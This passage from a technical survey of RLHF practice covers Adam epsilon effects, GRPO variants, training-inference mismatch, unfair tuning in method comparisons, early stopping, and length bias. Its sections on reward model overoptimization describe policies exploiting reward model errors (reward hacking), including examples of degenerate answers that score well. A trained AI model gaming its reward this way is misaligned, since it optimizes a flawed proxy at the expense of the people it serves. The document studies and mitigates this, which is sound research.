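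With the common value $b_2=0.999$, the factor $\sqrt{1-b_2^t}$ is 0.032 at the first update. An epsilon of 0.00001 is therefore effectively about 0.0000003 in PyTorch, while in TensorFlow it stays at 0.00001. The effective value in PyTorch grows to about 0.000003 after 100 updates and 0.000008 after 1,000, so the two versions differ most at the start.

The effect depends on the size of the gradient. The next table gives the size of the first update as a fraction of the learning rate.

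| Gradient of the weight | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 76% |
| 0.0001 | 91% | 24% |
| 0.00001 | 50% | 3% |

TensorFlow's version of Adam makes much smaller updates to weights with small gradients, while PyTorch's version updates them at close to the full step size. No fixed epsilon in PyTorch reproduces the TensorFlow behaviour, because the required value changes with every update.

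Huang and colleagues measured the consequences by giving both programs the same prompts, answers and rewards. After two passes, the policies compared as follows with the policy that had written the answers:

| | OpenAI's program, TensorFlow Adam | New program, PyTorch Adam | New program, TensorFlow-style Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
| Tokens clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
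| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the approximate KL divergence was about six times as large as with TensorFlow's, and clipping was 4.4 times as frequent. One token became 1.81 times as likely, far above the 1.2 threshold set by the clip range of 0.2. Switching to a custom TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch removed nearly all of the difference, so the Adam implementation was almost certainly the cause.

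Larger first steps can affect the rest of the run because they raise the KL penalty on the next batch. Huang and colleagues found that the two optimizers performed roughly the same on the smallest GPT-2. On GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused large spikes in both score and KL divergence, especially on the cheerful-style task. With one seed, the KL divergence reached 17.5 nats, nearly three times the target of 6, which they took as a sign of overoptimization. They did not establish why the larger model was affected more, but its individual gradients may be smaller, which would give epsilon more influence.

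The GPT-2 results are old, and a team that works entirely in PyTorch won't encounter this discrepancy, but its first few updates can still be larger than the gradients justify. A learning rate that rises gradually from zero would reduce their size. Reports should therefore list epsilon and the warmup schedule next to the learning rate.

### Recent ablations of RLOO and GRPO variants

Researchers still disagree about how to implement methods that drop the value model. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation within each group, a variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division, and REINFORCE++ normalizes over the whole batch. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested such choices one at a time in a single codebase. The experiments trained base (pretrained-only) and instruction-tuned versions of the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. Every run used a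 learning rate of one millionth and 1,024 answers per batch, eight for each of 128 prompts.

On easy problems, dividing by the standard deviation produced very large advantages, because the policy soon answered nearly all of them correctly and the rewards hardly varied. Removing the division made training more stable. On hard problems, where the rewards stayed varied, removing it made little difference. The best combination subtracted the average of each prompt's group and divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which is less likely to be tiny.

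The best clip range depended on the starting model. Raising only the upper limit, from 0.2 to 0.28, helped instruction-tuned models keep their answers varied and improved their accuracy. For base models, it had little effect or made accuracy worse. Only about 0.3 percent of tokens reached the clipping limit in training those models.

The limit may matter because it affects which tokens are clipped. At 0.2, clipping mostly affected words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new step of reasoning. At 0.28, it shifted to common words such as "is" and "the". The 4B instruction-tuned model did best at 0.32, the highest limit tested, and the 8B one did best at 0.28. A default taken from one model's recipe may therefore be a poor choice for another model, even in the same family.

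These differences should be interpreted with some caution. Reinforcement learning raised the instruction-tuned models' accuracy by only about 2 percent, which left little room for one setting to beat another. The shaded bands around the learning curves show how much each smoothed curve oscillates, not how much results vary between repeated runs. All the rewards came from mathematics problems with known answers. The collapse in variance on easy problems may be less severe with a learned reward model, because its continuous scores rarely tie.

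There is less evidence from training on preferences. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes techniques that together extended stable RLHF training from 350 to 950 steps with a 7B reward model. They included a KL penalty in the loss and averaging the loss over answers instead of tokens. The main comparison changes several settings at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

### Sampler-trainer mismatch

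Current systems usually generate answers with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with a separate training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows, for one sentence from a Qwen3-8B answer, that the two engines can assign different probabilities to the same tokens even with identical weights. When this happens, the policy that generated the answer differs slightly from the one the training engine updates.

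The cause is rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results, and the two engines organize their calculations differently. Low precision makes the differences larger. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, stores values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. If one engine computes a logit of 20.06 and the other 20.07, BF16 rounds them to 20 and 20.125, which changes the token's odds by 13 percent. FP16, another 16-bit format, uses steps of about 0.016 in this range and would round both to the same value.

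PPO's ratio can hide this problem. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two quantities that code often mixes:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta)}{\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta_{\mathrm{old}})}}_{\text{update ratio}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta_{\mathrm{old}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{infer}}(\theta_{\mathrm{old}})}}_{\text{mismatch ratio}}$$

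If the trainer recomputes the old log-probabilities, the update ratio is exactly 1 at the first update and the dropout test passes, regardless of what the sampler did. If the code takes the old log-probabilities from the sampler, PPO's ratio is the update ratio multiplied by the mismatch ratio between trainer and sampler. PPO's ratio then differs from 1 at the first update even with dropout off, and rounding differences partly determine which tokens are clipped. A report should name the program that supplied the old log-probabilities, and the logs should record the mismatch ratio separately.

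Small differences add up over long answers. If the two engines' log-probabilities differ randomly by about 0.02 per token, the probabilities they assign to a 1,000-token answer will typically differ by a factor of nearly 2.

One remedy, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution by the mismatch ratio, up to a fixed maximum. The maximum prevents a few tokens with extreme ratios from dominating the update, but it leaves some bias. The correction also adjusts only for the probability of each token given the preceding text, not for the probability that the sampler produced that preceding text.

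Other remedies address the cause of the difference. *FP8-RL* (2026) cites an argument by Qi and colleagues that BF16 rounding is a root cause and that using FP16 in both engines greatly reduces the mismatch. In models that send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, known as experts, rounding can also change which experts process a token. For these models, *FP8-RL* describes a method that records which experts the sampler used and uses the same ones during training.

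*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) tested the effect of the mismatch most directly. It changed the low-level code in vLLM and FSDP so that both gave identical probabilities, even when vLLM split the model across four chips and FSDP did not. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training then converged faster and reached higher rewards than with ordinary BF16. This is good evidence that the mismatch harms training, at least in that setting.

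When a system lets the sampler fall behind the trainer to save time, outdated weights add to the mismatch caused by rounding. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the numerical difference stays roughly constant during training, while the gap from outdated weights grows with the size of the updates. In its experiments, how well each correction worked depended on the source of the mismatch. Changing the number format is therefore unlikely to fix the problem when the sampler is several updates behind.

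Most of this research uses reasoning tasks with checkable answers. The rounding errors are the same regardless of the reward source, but they accumulate over less text in preference-based runs with short answers.

### Comparisons in which only one method was tuned

With so many settings, a comparison between algorithms can easily become a comparison of how much each was tuned. The usual worry is that researchers tune their own method and run the baseline on defaults, but Brown and colleagues did something closer to the reverse. They compared their KL-regularized Q-learning with PPO on the TRL library's default settings, which they say earlier work had already optimized for PPO. The PPO code also whitened its advantages, a step with no equivalent in the new method.

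The two methods reached similar rewards, which is more impressive given the new one's handicap, but this doesn't show how they would compare after equal tuning. A judge model also preferred the new method's answers at every KL coefficient tested. That result is weaker because the comparison used only 32 prompts per dataset, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge wide confidence intervals.

Giving both methods the same settings doesn't guarantee fairness either. Huang and colleagues trained reward models and DPO models with the same learning rate, batch size and data order, and called this a fair comparison. DPO ranked the validation pairs less accurately at all three model sizes and across four seeds. But they suggest that DPO has the harder task, since it must change the probabilities of many tokens to express a preference that a reward model can express through one output layer. If so, DPO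 may need a different learning rate. Tuning each method separately would show whether DPO does worse in general or only with these settings.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the best-known comparison of the two methods, trained a 13B Llama 2 model, already fine-tuned on instructions, with each method on five preference datasets. On average across a broad set of benchmarks, PPO scored 0.7 points higher. It scored higher with all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, which supports a real difference between the two recipes. But the paper also reports that tuning PPO's KL coefficient (β) was important for performance. With an average gap this small, a better β or learning rate for either method could change the size of the gap and perhaps reverse it.

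The safety result warrants even more caution, because PPO's average advantage of 2.3 points over DPO on the safety benchmarks came entirely from one dataset, the 2023 Chatbot Arena conversations. On that dataset, the PPO model scored 79.4 and the DPO model 67.3, both far below the starting model's 91.8. On the other four datasets, PPO averaged 0.2 points lower than DPO.

The Chatbot Arena result may reflect how far each method moved the model. The paper suggests that the volunteers who rated those conversations tended to prefer more toxic answers, so a policy that followed their preferences less closely would lose less safety. The PPO model also gained less in instruction following and truthfulness on that dataset, which fits this explanation. If PPO optimized those preferences less strongly, a larger β might have given DPO the same protection. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence,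 after an equal number of tuning runs, would separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of optimization strength.

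## Deciding when to stop training the reward model and the policy

In RLHF, "early stopping" can mean ending the reward model's training before it memorizes its preference pairs, or ending the policy's training before it exploits the reward model's errors. Held-out preference pairs help researchers decide when to stop the reward model, but they are little help with the policy, which soon writes answers unlike those in the pairs. Researchers who report early stopping should therefore name the model they stopped and the signal they used.

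### Passes over the preference data

All four papers compared earlier trained their reward models for a single epoch. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that with more epochs, the reward model quickly overfitted and its validation loss clearly got worse. The model was less sensitive to the learning rate, which could change by up to 50 percent with little effect.

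*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why brief training works. It considers a simple case in which each answer has its own score and all scores start equal. After one gradient step, each answer's score has changed in proportion to its wins minus its losses. Suppose answer A won its only comparison and answer B won eight out of ten. Their totals are 1 and 6, so B ranks higher. If training continued until it fitted the data perfectly, A's score would rise without limit because A never lost, and a single comparison would put A above B. A real reward model shares its weights across answers, so this result explains the mechanism but does not determine how many epochs to use.

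Gao and colleagues tested whether extra passes could replace extra data. Their losses on held-out pairs were as follows, where guessing would give 0.693:

| Comparisons | Passes | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.655 |

Four passes over 2,000 comparisons processed as many examples as one pass over 8,000, but reduced the loss only 7 percent as much. The extra passes didn't change the gold score, while four times as much data raised it substantially. This lack of harm seems to conflict with the InstructGPT result. One possible reason is that the labels contained no noise, because the gold model always marked its higher-scoring answer as preferred. Memorizing human labels is riskier, since people often disagree.

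Later evidence is mixed. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) trained reward models until accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs, and found no significant drop in accuracy even after five. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models saw the same data a second time. It instead trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality samples and then moved to about 350,000 better ones, with a lower learning rate. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reported that training for more than one epoch can help, contrary to accepted practice.

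Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of measure. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, but the loss also depends on the size of the gap. Suppose a reward model is right on 69 percent of pairs and always separates the two answers by 0.8 points, which gives a loss of 0.62. If further training doubles every gap, the accuracy stays at 69 percent but the loss rises to 0.68, because the wrong predictions are now more confident. A team tracking loss would then stop training sooner than one tracking accuracy.

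Doubling the gaps between reward scores halves the effective KL coefficient, so a team that trains its reward model for longer needs to remeasure the spread of the scores before reusing an old β.

One epoch is still a sensible default for noisy human labels, particularly with a large model that memorizes easily. Saving several checkpoints and comparing their loss and accuracy on held-out pairs takes few extra resources.

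### Whether accuracy predicts the policy's quality

Even a well-chosen reward model checkpoint may be a poor guide for the policy. In the 2024 reproduction, Huang and colleagues compared their reward models' choices with both GPT-3.5's choices and the human labels.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human labels | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.628 | About 0.37 |
| 2.8B | 0.669 | 0.726 |
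| 6.9B | 0.689 | 0.767 |

From the smallest reward model to the next size up, accuracy rose by 4 points and agreement with GPT-3.5 rose by about 35 points. The 1B reward model disagreed with GPT-3.5 more than half the time. Since GPT-3.5 also judged the final summaries, the 1B policies were optimizing a reward that often conflicted with the judge's choices. Accuracy also didn't predict which runs would fail, since two of the four 1B policies collapsed even though accuracy varied by only about 0.002 across their seeds.

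*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains one reason why accuracy is insufficient. A policy learns from differences between the scores of answers it is likely to give. Suppose one reward model scores three such answers 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the answers correctly, but the variance of the second model's scores is 1,600 times smaller. The paper proves a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement. If everything else stays the same, this bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so it is about 12 times higher for the second model.

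Rescaling the scores would fix a reward model whose scores are narrow everywhere, but not one that separates terrible answers widely and barely distinguishes between the answers the policy actually gives. The same reward model can therefore work well with one policy and poorly with another. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy with higher variance could even produce a better policy than training on the ground truth reward.

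Policies can learn at different speeds under different reward models, which complicates comparisons that train every policy for the same number of steps. A less accurate reward model may appear better because its policy learned faster, while the policy trained on the more accurate one still had room to improve. Comparing the best checkpoint from each run would separate how good a policy gets from how fast it learns.

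*R-Align* (2026) measured how well the accuracy of generative reward models, which write out reasons before choosing an answer, predicts the performance of policies trained with them. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the correlation was only 0.366, compared with 0.947 for a stricter score that also checks the reasons. The weak correlation for accuracy partly reflects how similar the models were, since their accuracies all fell between 73 and 76 percent. Accuracy is a poor way to choose among good reward models, though it may still distinguish them from bad ones.

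Malik and colleagues reached a similar view with a harder test, in which the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Scores on their benchmark correlated strongly with results from best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. For PPO, the benchmark was useful but insufficient. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was not always the best choice, because performance could fall significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

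Best-of-n needs no policy training, so it can screen reward models on the policy's own answers with little compute. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses both best-of-n and PPO to check whether its benchmark predicts policy quality, and reports a higher correlation than other benchmarks achieve. A short PPO run with each final candidate takes more compute, but it tests the reward model as the team will use it.

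### Finding the peak of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as their gold standard. Their proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the main policy had 1.2 billion. Most runs had no KL penalty to limit how far the policy moved from the reference policy.

They described the gold reward as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With $a$ and $b$ in place of the paper's α and β, to avoid confusion with the KL coefficient, the formula for reinforcement learning is

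$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The term with $a$ represents improvement, and the term with $b$ represents the growing damage from overoptimization. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd}=a-b\log d-b=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=e^{\,a/b-1}.$$

The gain at the peak is $b\,d^*$. With illustrative values of $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the peak is at $d^*=4.48$, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and the gain is 1.79.

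Without a penalty, the KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew in proportion to the steps. If a run lasts $k$ times as long as the ideal run, its gain is

$$R(kd^*)=b\,d^*\,k\,(1-\log k).$$

The fraction of the best gain that the run keeps, $k(1-\log k)$, doesn't depend on $a$ or $b$.

| Steps, relative to the ideal | KL divergence, in nats | Gain in gold reward | Share of the best gain |
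|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.52 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 11 | 1.73 | 97% |
| 1 | 20 | 1.79 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 45 | 1.60 | 89% |
| 2 | 80 | 1.10 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 148 | 0 | 0% |

Training for half the ideal length loses 15 percent of the gain, while training for twice the ideal length loses 39 percent. At 2.72 times the ideal length, the policy is no better than when it started. If the formula is even roughly right, a team that doesn't know where the peak is should err toward stopping early.

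The peak's location is very sensitive to $b$. With $a$ still at 1, the best divergence is about 7 nats when $b$ is 0.5 and about 106 nats when $b$ is 0.3. Gao and colleagues found that $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, while $a$ stayed nearly constant, so a policy can be optimized much further against a better reward model before reaching the peak. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at nearly the same divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter one, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

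The strongest evidence for this approach comes from the related formula for best-of-n, $R=d(a-bd)$. The team chose it using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The form of the reinforcement learning formula was not tested in advance this way, and it can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. The team also mostly used default PPO settings and cautioned that other settings might give different trends.

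Averages over many prompts hide a lot of variation. One prompt in the experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. A team can't find the peak by reading a few sample answers at each checkpoint.

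These models are old, but the basic pattern held in Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiment, described earlier, where unpenalized PPO peaked at 27 nats and GRPO at 39. The main weakness of both experiments is that the gold reward was a model's score. Gao and colleagues point out that their design leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what people want. A policy could exploit that gap while the gold score was still rising, so the real peak may come earlier.

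### Retraining the reward model during the run

After stopping, a team can collect new labels on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue training the policy. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in each round and that the distances $d$ add up. Splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds then adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold reward. In the example above, splitting the distance into three rounds would add 1.97 to the gain of 1.79, and splitting it into five would add only another 0.92.

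*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a simulated gold reward. Overoptimization decreased from round to round as the reward models improved, but the benefit began to level off after three rounds and overoptimization never disappeared. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust choice, though it limited how far the policy could improve. It may have been safer because a policy continued from the previous round keeps whatever it learned from the previous reward model's mistakes.

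### KL penalties, ensembles and early stopping

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several KL penalties to see whether a penalty does anything that early stopping can't. For a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size, the curves of gold score against KL divergence overlapped. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier but didn't improve it at a given divergence. They called the effect "akin to early stopping" and warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

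The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, so a penalized run can score higher than an unpenalized one on the training metric without scoring any higher on the gold reward.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, changed the reward as well. They trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds, which changed the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data. The reward models then made somewhat different mistakes, and the policy had to satisfy all of them. Suppose five reward models score an answer 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 5.0. There are several ways to combine the scores:

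| Method | Reward | Effect of the outlying 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.60 | Raises the reward |
| Lowest score | 1.90 | None |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.88 | Lowers the reward |

The experiment used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The researchers also ran versions with a quarter of the labels reversed to imitate human disagreement. Without a KL penalty, using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models or subtracting the variance of the scores reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a β of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. One policy trained with a single reward model answered a question about the airport nearest Seattle by repeating many times that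 it was a major hub.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. If a penalty works like early stopping, a large β makes the run settle before it reaches the peak, which avoids a decline but gives up some of the gain. That fits what Coste and colleagues saw with a single reward model. With their ensemble, a small penalty was enough because the ensemble had made the reward harder to exploit. The experiment shows that combining an ensemble with a small penalty works, but not that a penalty beats well-timed stopping for the same reward.

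Coste and colleagues extended some runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, saw no decline with the ensembles, and concluded that ensembling removes the need for early stopping. Runs of that length, with small models and a simulated gold reward, are too limited to support that conclusion. Ensemble members trained on the same data can also share a mistake, in which case even the lowest score is too high. In a 2023 paper, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, and found that they work better when the members also differ in their pretraining.

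Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one model three output layers and used the lowest of the three scores. Over three seeds and 15 epochs of PPO, this method reached a similar gold reward to three separate reward models while using less memory and time. The shared model also needed only one epoch of training, compared with three for each separate model. The method needs testing on larger models, because the policy and reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and output layers that share everything else seem especially likely to share errors.

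*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a statistical detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. With a standard reward model, this produced higher win rates than a KL penalty did, as judged by GPT-4. The paper attributes the difference to the penalty restricting how far the policy could improve. A different β might have narrowed the gap, but the result supports the idea that a good stopping signal can at least partly replace the penalty.

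### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it can still overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on Reddit summaries with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human summaries.

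Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse. The usual practice of training for a full epoch and keeping the last checkpoint would have missed the best model. Because the evaluation covered only four intermediate checkpoints per run, the true peak may have come even earlier.

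The formula for the gold reward also fitted these results when win rates replaced the gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in $d$. The data therefore support a rise and fall but don't establish the exact shape of the curve.

IPO overoptimized less, probably because of its loss. Let $x$ be β times the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' log-probability ratios. DPO's loss, $-\log\sigma(x)$, keeps falling as $x$ grows, so widening the gap always lowers it. IPO's loss, $(x-1)^2$, is lowest at $x=1$, so once $x$ exceeds 1, minimizing the loss narrows the gap.

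Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between DPO's win rate and either its training loss or its accuracy on preference pairs, so neither measure showed when to stop training. They attribute this to the finite set of comparisons, which gives no information about most possible answers. Suppose one labeler prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared answer C with anything. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does the same. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1, 1 and 98 percent.

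A falling probability for the preferred answers isn't a reliable reason to stop either. In these experiments, win rates improved at first as that probability fell and declined only later. DPO runs therefore need the same outside checks as PPO runs, starting well before the end of the first epoch.

### Choosing a stopping rule for the policy

The two collapsed 1B runs from the 2024 reproduction are a useful test of the options. They used the same written recipe as the other seeds, but their KL divergences reached about 50 and 85 nats.

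| Signal for stopping | Result on the collapsed 1B runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of episodes | Missed them: every seed ran for 1,000,000 | The same length can mean very different amounts of optimization |
| Penalized reward | Missed them: their reward was higher than the other seeds' | Rises during overoptimization |
| KL budget | Would have caught both with a limit below 50 nats | The right limit varies between setups |
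| Held-out judge | Caught them, but only after training | Can share the reward model's biases |
| Human checks | Would have caught them easily, because the words ran together | Expensive, and people can miss errors in fluent answers |

Stopping after a fixed number of episodes is the easiest rule to reproduce, and it leaves no room to pick a checkpoint that makes the results look better. But it controls how much compute a run uses more than how well the run turns out. It works best when earlier runs with several seeds have shown that the whole planned range is safe.

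A KL budget accounts for how fast the policy changes in each run, and it is easy to add because most training code already logs the divergence. A budget from one project shouldn't be reused in another, because the best divergence depends heavily on the reward model. It also depends on the method, since reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues add that a small, well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially with little divergence, while other changes increase divergence without affecting the reward.

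A suitable divergence limit also depends on how the code measures divergence. Coste and colleagues report half the average squared log-ratio, the $k_2$ estimator described earlier. If an answer's log-ratio is 10 nats, the ordinary estimate is 10, but $k_2$ gives 50. A limit read from a plot of one estimate could be far too loose or too strict for the other.

A held-out judge, such as a different reward model or a strong language model, measures quality more directly. Its errors should differ as much as possible from those of the training reward model. If both score confident answers too highly, for instance, the judge's score will keep rising with the training reward.

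Selecting the highest-scoring of many checkpoints also inflates its measured quality. With 200 test prompts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 5 points above the true win rate on average. Errors are usually correlated when every checkpoint answers the same prompts, which makes the effect smaller, but the final score should still come from new prompts.

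*EvalStop* (2026) tested a rule of this kind for platforms that train many models at once. In its simulations, 98 percent of the runs that the rule stopped were overoptimizing, and it wrongly stopped only 1.5 percent of healthy runs. The simpler alternatives were to stop every run at a fixed point or when its loss stopped falling. At similar compute savings, they either stopped far too many healthy runs or caught only half as many overoptimizing ones. All these figures come from simulation, and the paper names testing on real training records as the next step. They show how much a good evaluation signal helps, but a team would still have to find one.

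Human judgments are the closest measure of the actual goal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks, because a high reward model score isn't enough. Cost makes it hard to repeat these tests throughout training. Clearly distinguishing a 55 percent win rate from 50 percent takes about 400 comparisons, so testing ten checkpoints would take about 4,000.

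A practical approach is to set a maximum number of episodes and a KL limit in advance, save checkpoints often, and have an independent judge score them during the run. The run stops if the judge's score falls by more than its sampling error at two checkpoints in a row. People then compare the two or three best checkpoints on new prompts, including some that test safety. The report should state the stopping rule, the number of checkpoints compared, and the KL divergence of the released checkpoint, so that readers can tell whether the result is typical of the training recipe or only of its best checkpoint.

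## Controlling the length of answers

RLHF usually makes answers longer, partly because labelers tend to pick the longer of two answers when creating the preference data. The rest of the increase depends on how the code determines where an answer ends, what reward it assigns to an unfinished answer, and how much it weights each token in the loss.

### How preference data makes answers longer

The preference for length is often slight. In the data used in Huang and colleagues' summarization experiment, the median chosen summary has 32 tokens and the median rejected one has 30. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues measured this preference in three datasets and trained a reward model on each. The last row of the table gives the average correlation between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

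| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of answer | Long answers to general questions | Technical answers | Dialogue |
| Source of the preferences | Human labelers | Upvotes | Prompts asking a model for better or worse answers |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

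WebGPT's labelers had the weakest preference for longer answers, but its reward model's scores had the strongest correlation with length. Singhal and colleagues looked for the reason in the reward models' training. On most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed nearly equal. Where the scores were far apart, the reward model had usually favoured the longer answer, even when the labeler had not. Length is easy to learn, so a reward model can rely mainly on it when the other reasons for a preference are hard to detect.

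Optimization then amplifies the preference for longer answers. Suppose a reward model learned only that the longer answer wins 55.7 percent of the time. The best-fitting score gap is log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points. These experiments use β = 0.04. At that value, if half of the reference policy's answers are long, more than 99 percent of the optimal policy's answers are long.

Balancing the data by length helped only sometimes. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each length difference. On Stack, the resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 257 with the original data, and won 57 percent of comparisons against standard PPO. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely changed.

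*One Bias After Another* (2026) cites evidence that existing corrections for length bias often go too far and hurt performance. It suggests a more precise test that uses a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong answer to the same mathematics question. A good reward model's scores can still depend on length, but wordiness alone shouldn't make it score the wrong answer higher than a correct one.

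### EOS tokens and padding

The padding error described earlier, in which a model never learns to stop, arises because many scripts reuse the EOS token for padding. They do this because models such as GPT-2 have no padding token, since pretraining packs texts end to end. Both of Huang and colleagues' reproductions add a separate padding token. Printing one fine-tuning example, along with which tokens count towards the loss, shows whether a codebase includes the EOS token after the answer. Sampling some answers then shows how many end before the length limit.

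The same shortcut can change where the code reads the reward. Huang and colleagues' code finds the first padding token after the answer and steps back one place, which should give the EOS token. If EOS is also the padding token, this gives the last word or punctuation mark instead. In one summary, the reward model's output was 0.65 at the EOS token, 0.24 at the question mark before it and −1.83 at the word before that.

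The score can be read one token earlier, provided that reward model training and policy training use the same position. According to the 2023 write-up, OpenAI's later summarization code reads it there deliberately. However, a score read before the EOS token can't depend on whether the answer has ended, so a finished answer gets the same score as one that the length limit cut off at the same word. The policy then has to learn to stop from another rule.

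### Unfinished answers and the length limit

The usual rule gives unfinished answers a fixed low score. In their 2019 style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues required a period between tokens 16 and 24, cut the text there, and gave a score of −1 to any continuation without a period in that range. This controlled both the minimum and the maximum length. The −1 rule in the 2024 reproduction depends only on the EOS token, so it sets only a maximum.

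The reward scale affects how strongly a score of −1 discourages unfinished answers. In the reproduction, human summaries score 0 on average and the 6.9B reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1.91, so −1 is only about half a standard deviation below the human average. If the human summaries' scores are roughly normal with that standard deviation, about 30 percent of them would be below −1.

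The pressure to finish also changes during training. An unfinished answer to the relationship post would have outscored the supervised model's complete summary. Once the policy's summary scored 2.87, an unfinished answer would have scored 3.87 points lower. This probably did little harm in the reproduction, because the fine-tuning summaries all fit within the limit and the policy had already learned to stop. It is riskier for a policy that often exceeds the limit. A safer score for unfinished answers is one below nearly all the scores that the reference policy's complete answers receive.

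A length limit can hide a reward model's bias toward long answers. On Stack, the supervised model's answers were already close to the limit, and Singhal and colleagues think this is why more of the reward gain there came from features other than length. A team that reused the same reward model with a higher limit could get much longer answers.

Tight limits can also hurt accuracy on hard problems. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary GRPO with a version that cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the limit reduced average length from 5,788 tokens to 1,438, and the score fell only from 87.2 to 86.5. On the harder AIME 2024 competition problems, the score fell from 41.0 to 32.5.

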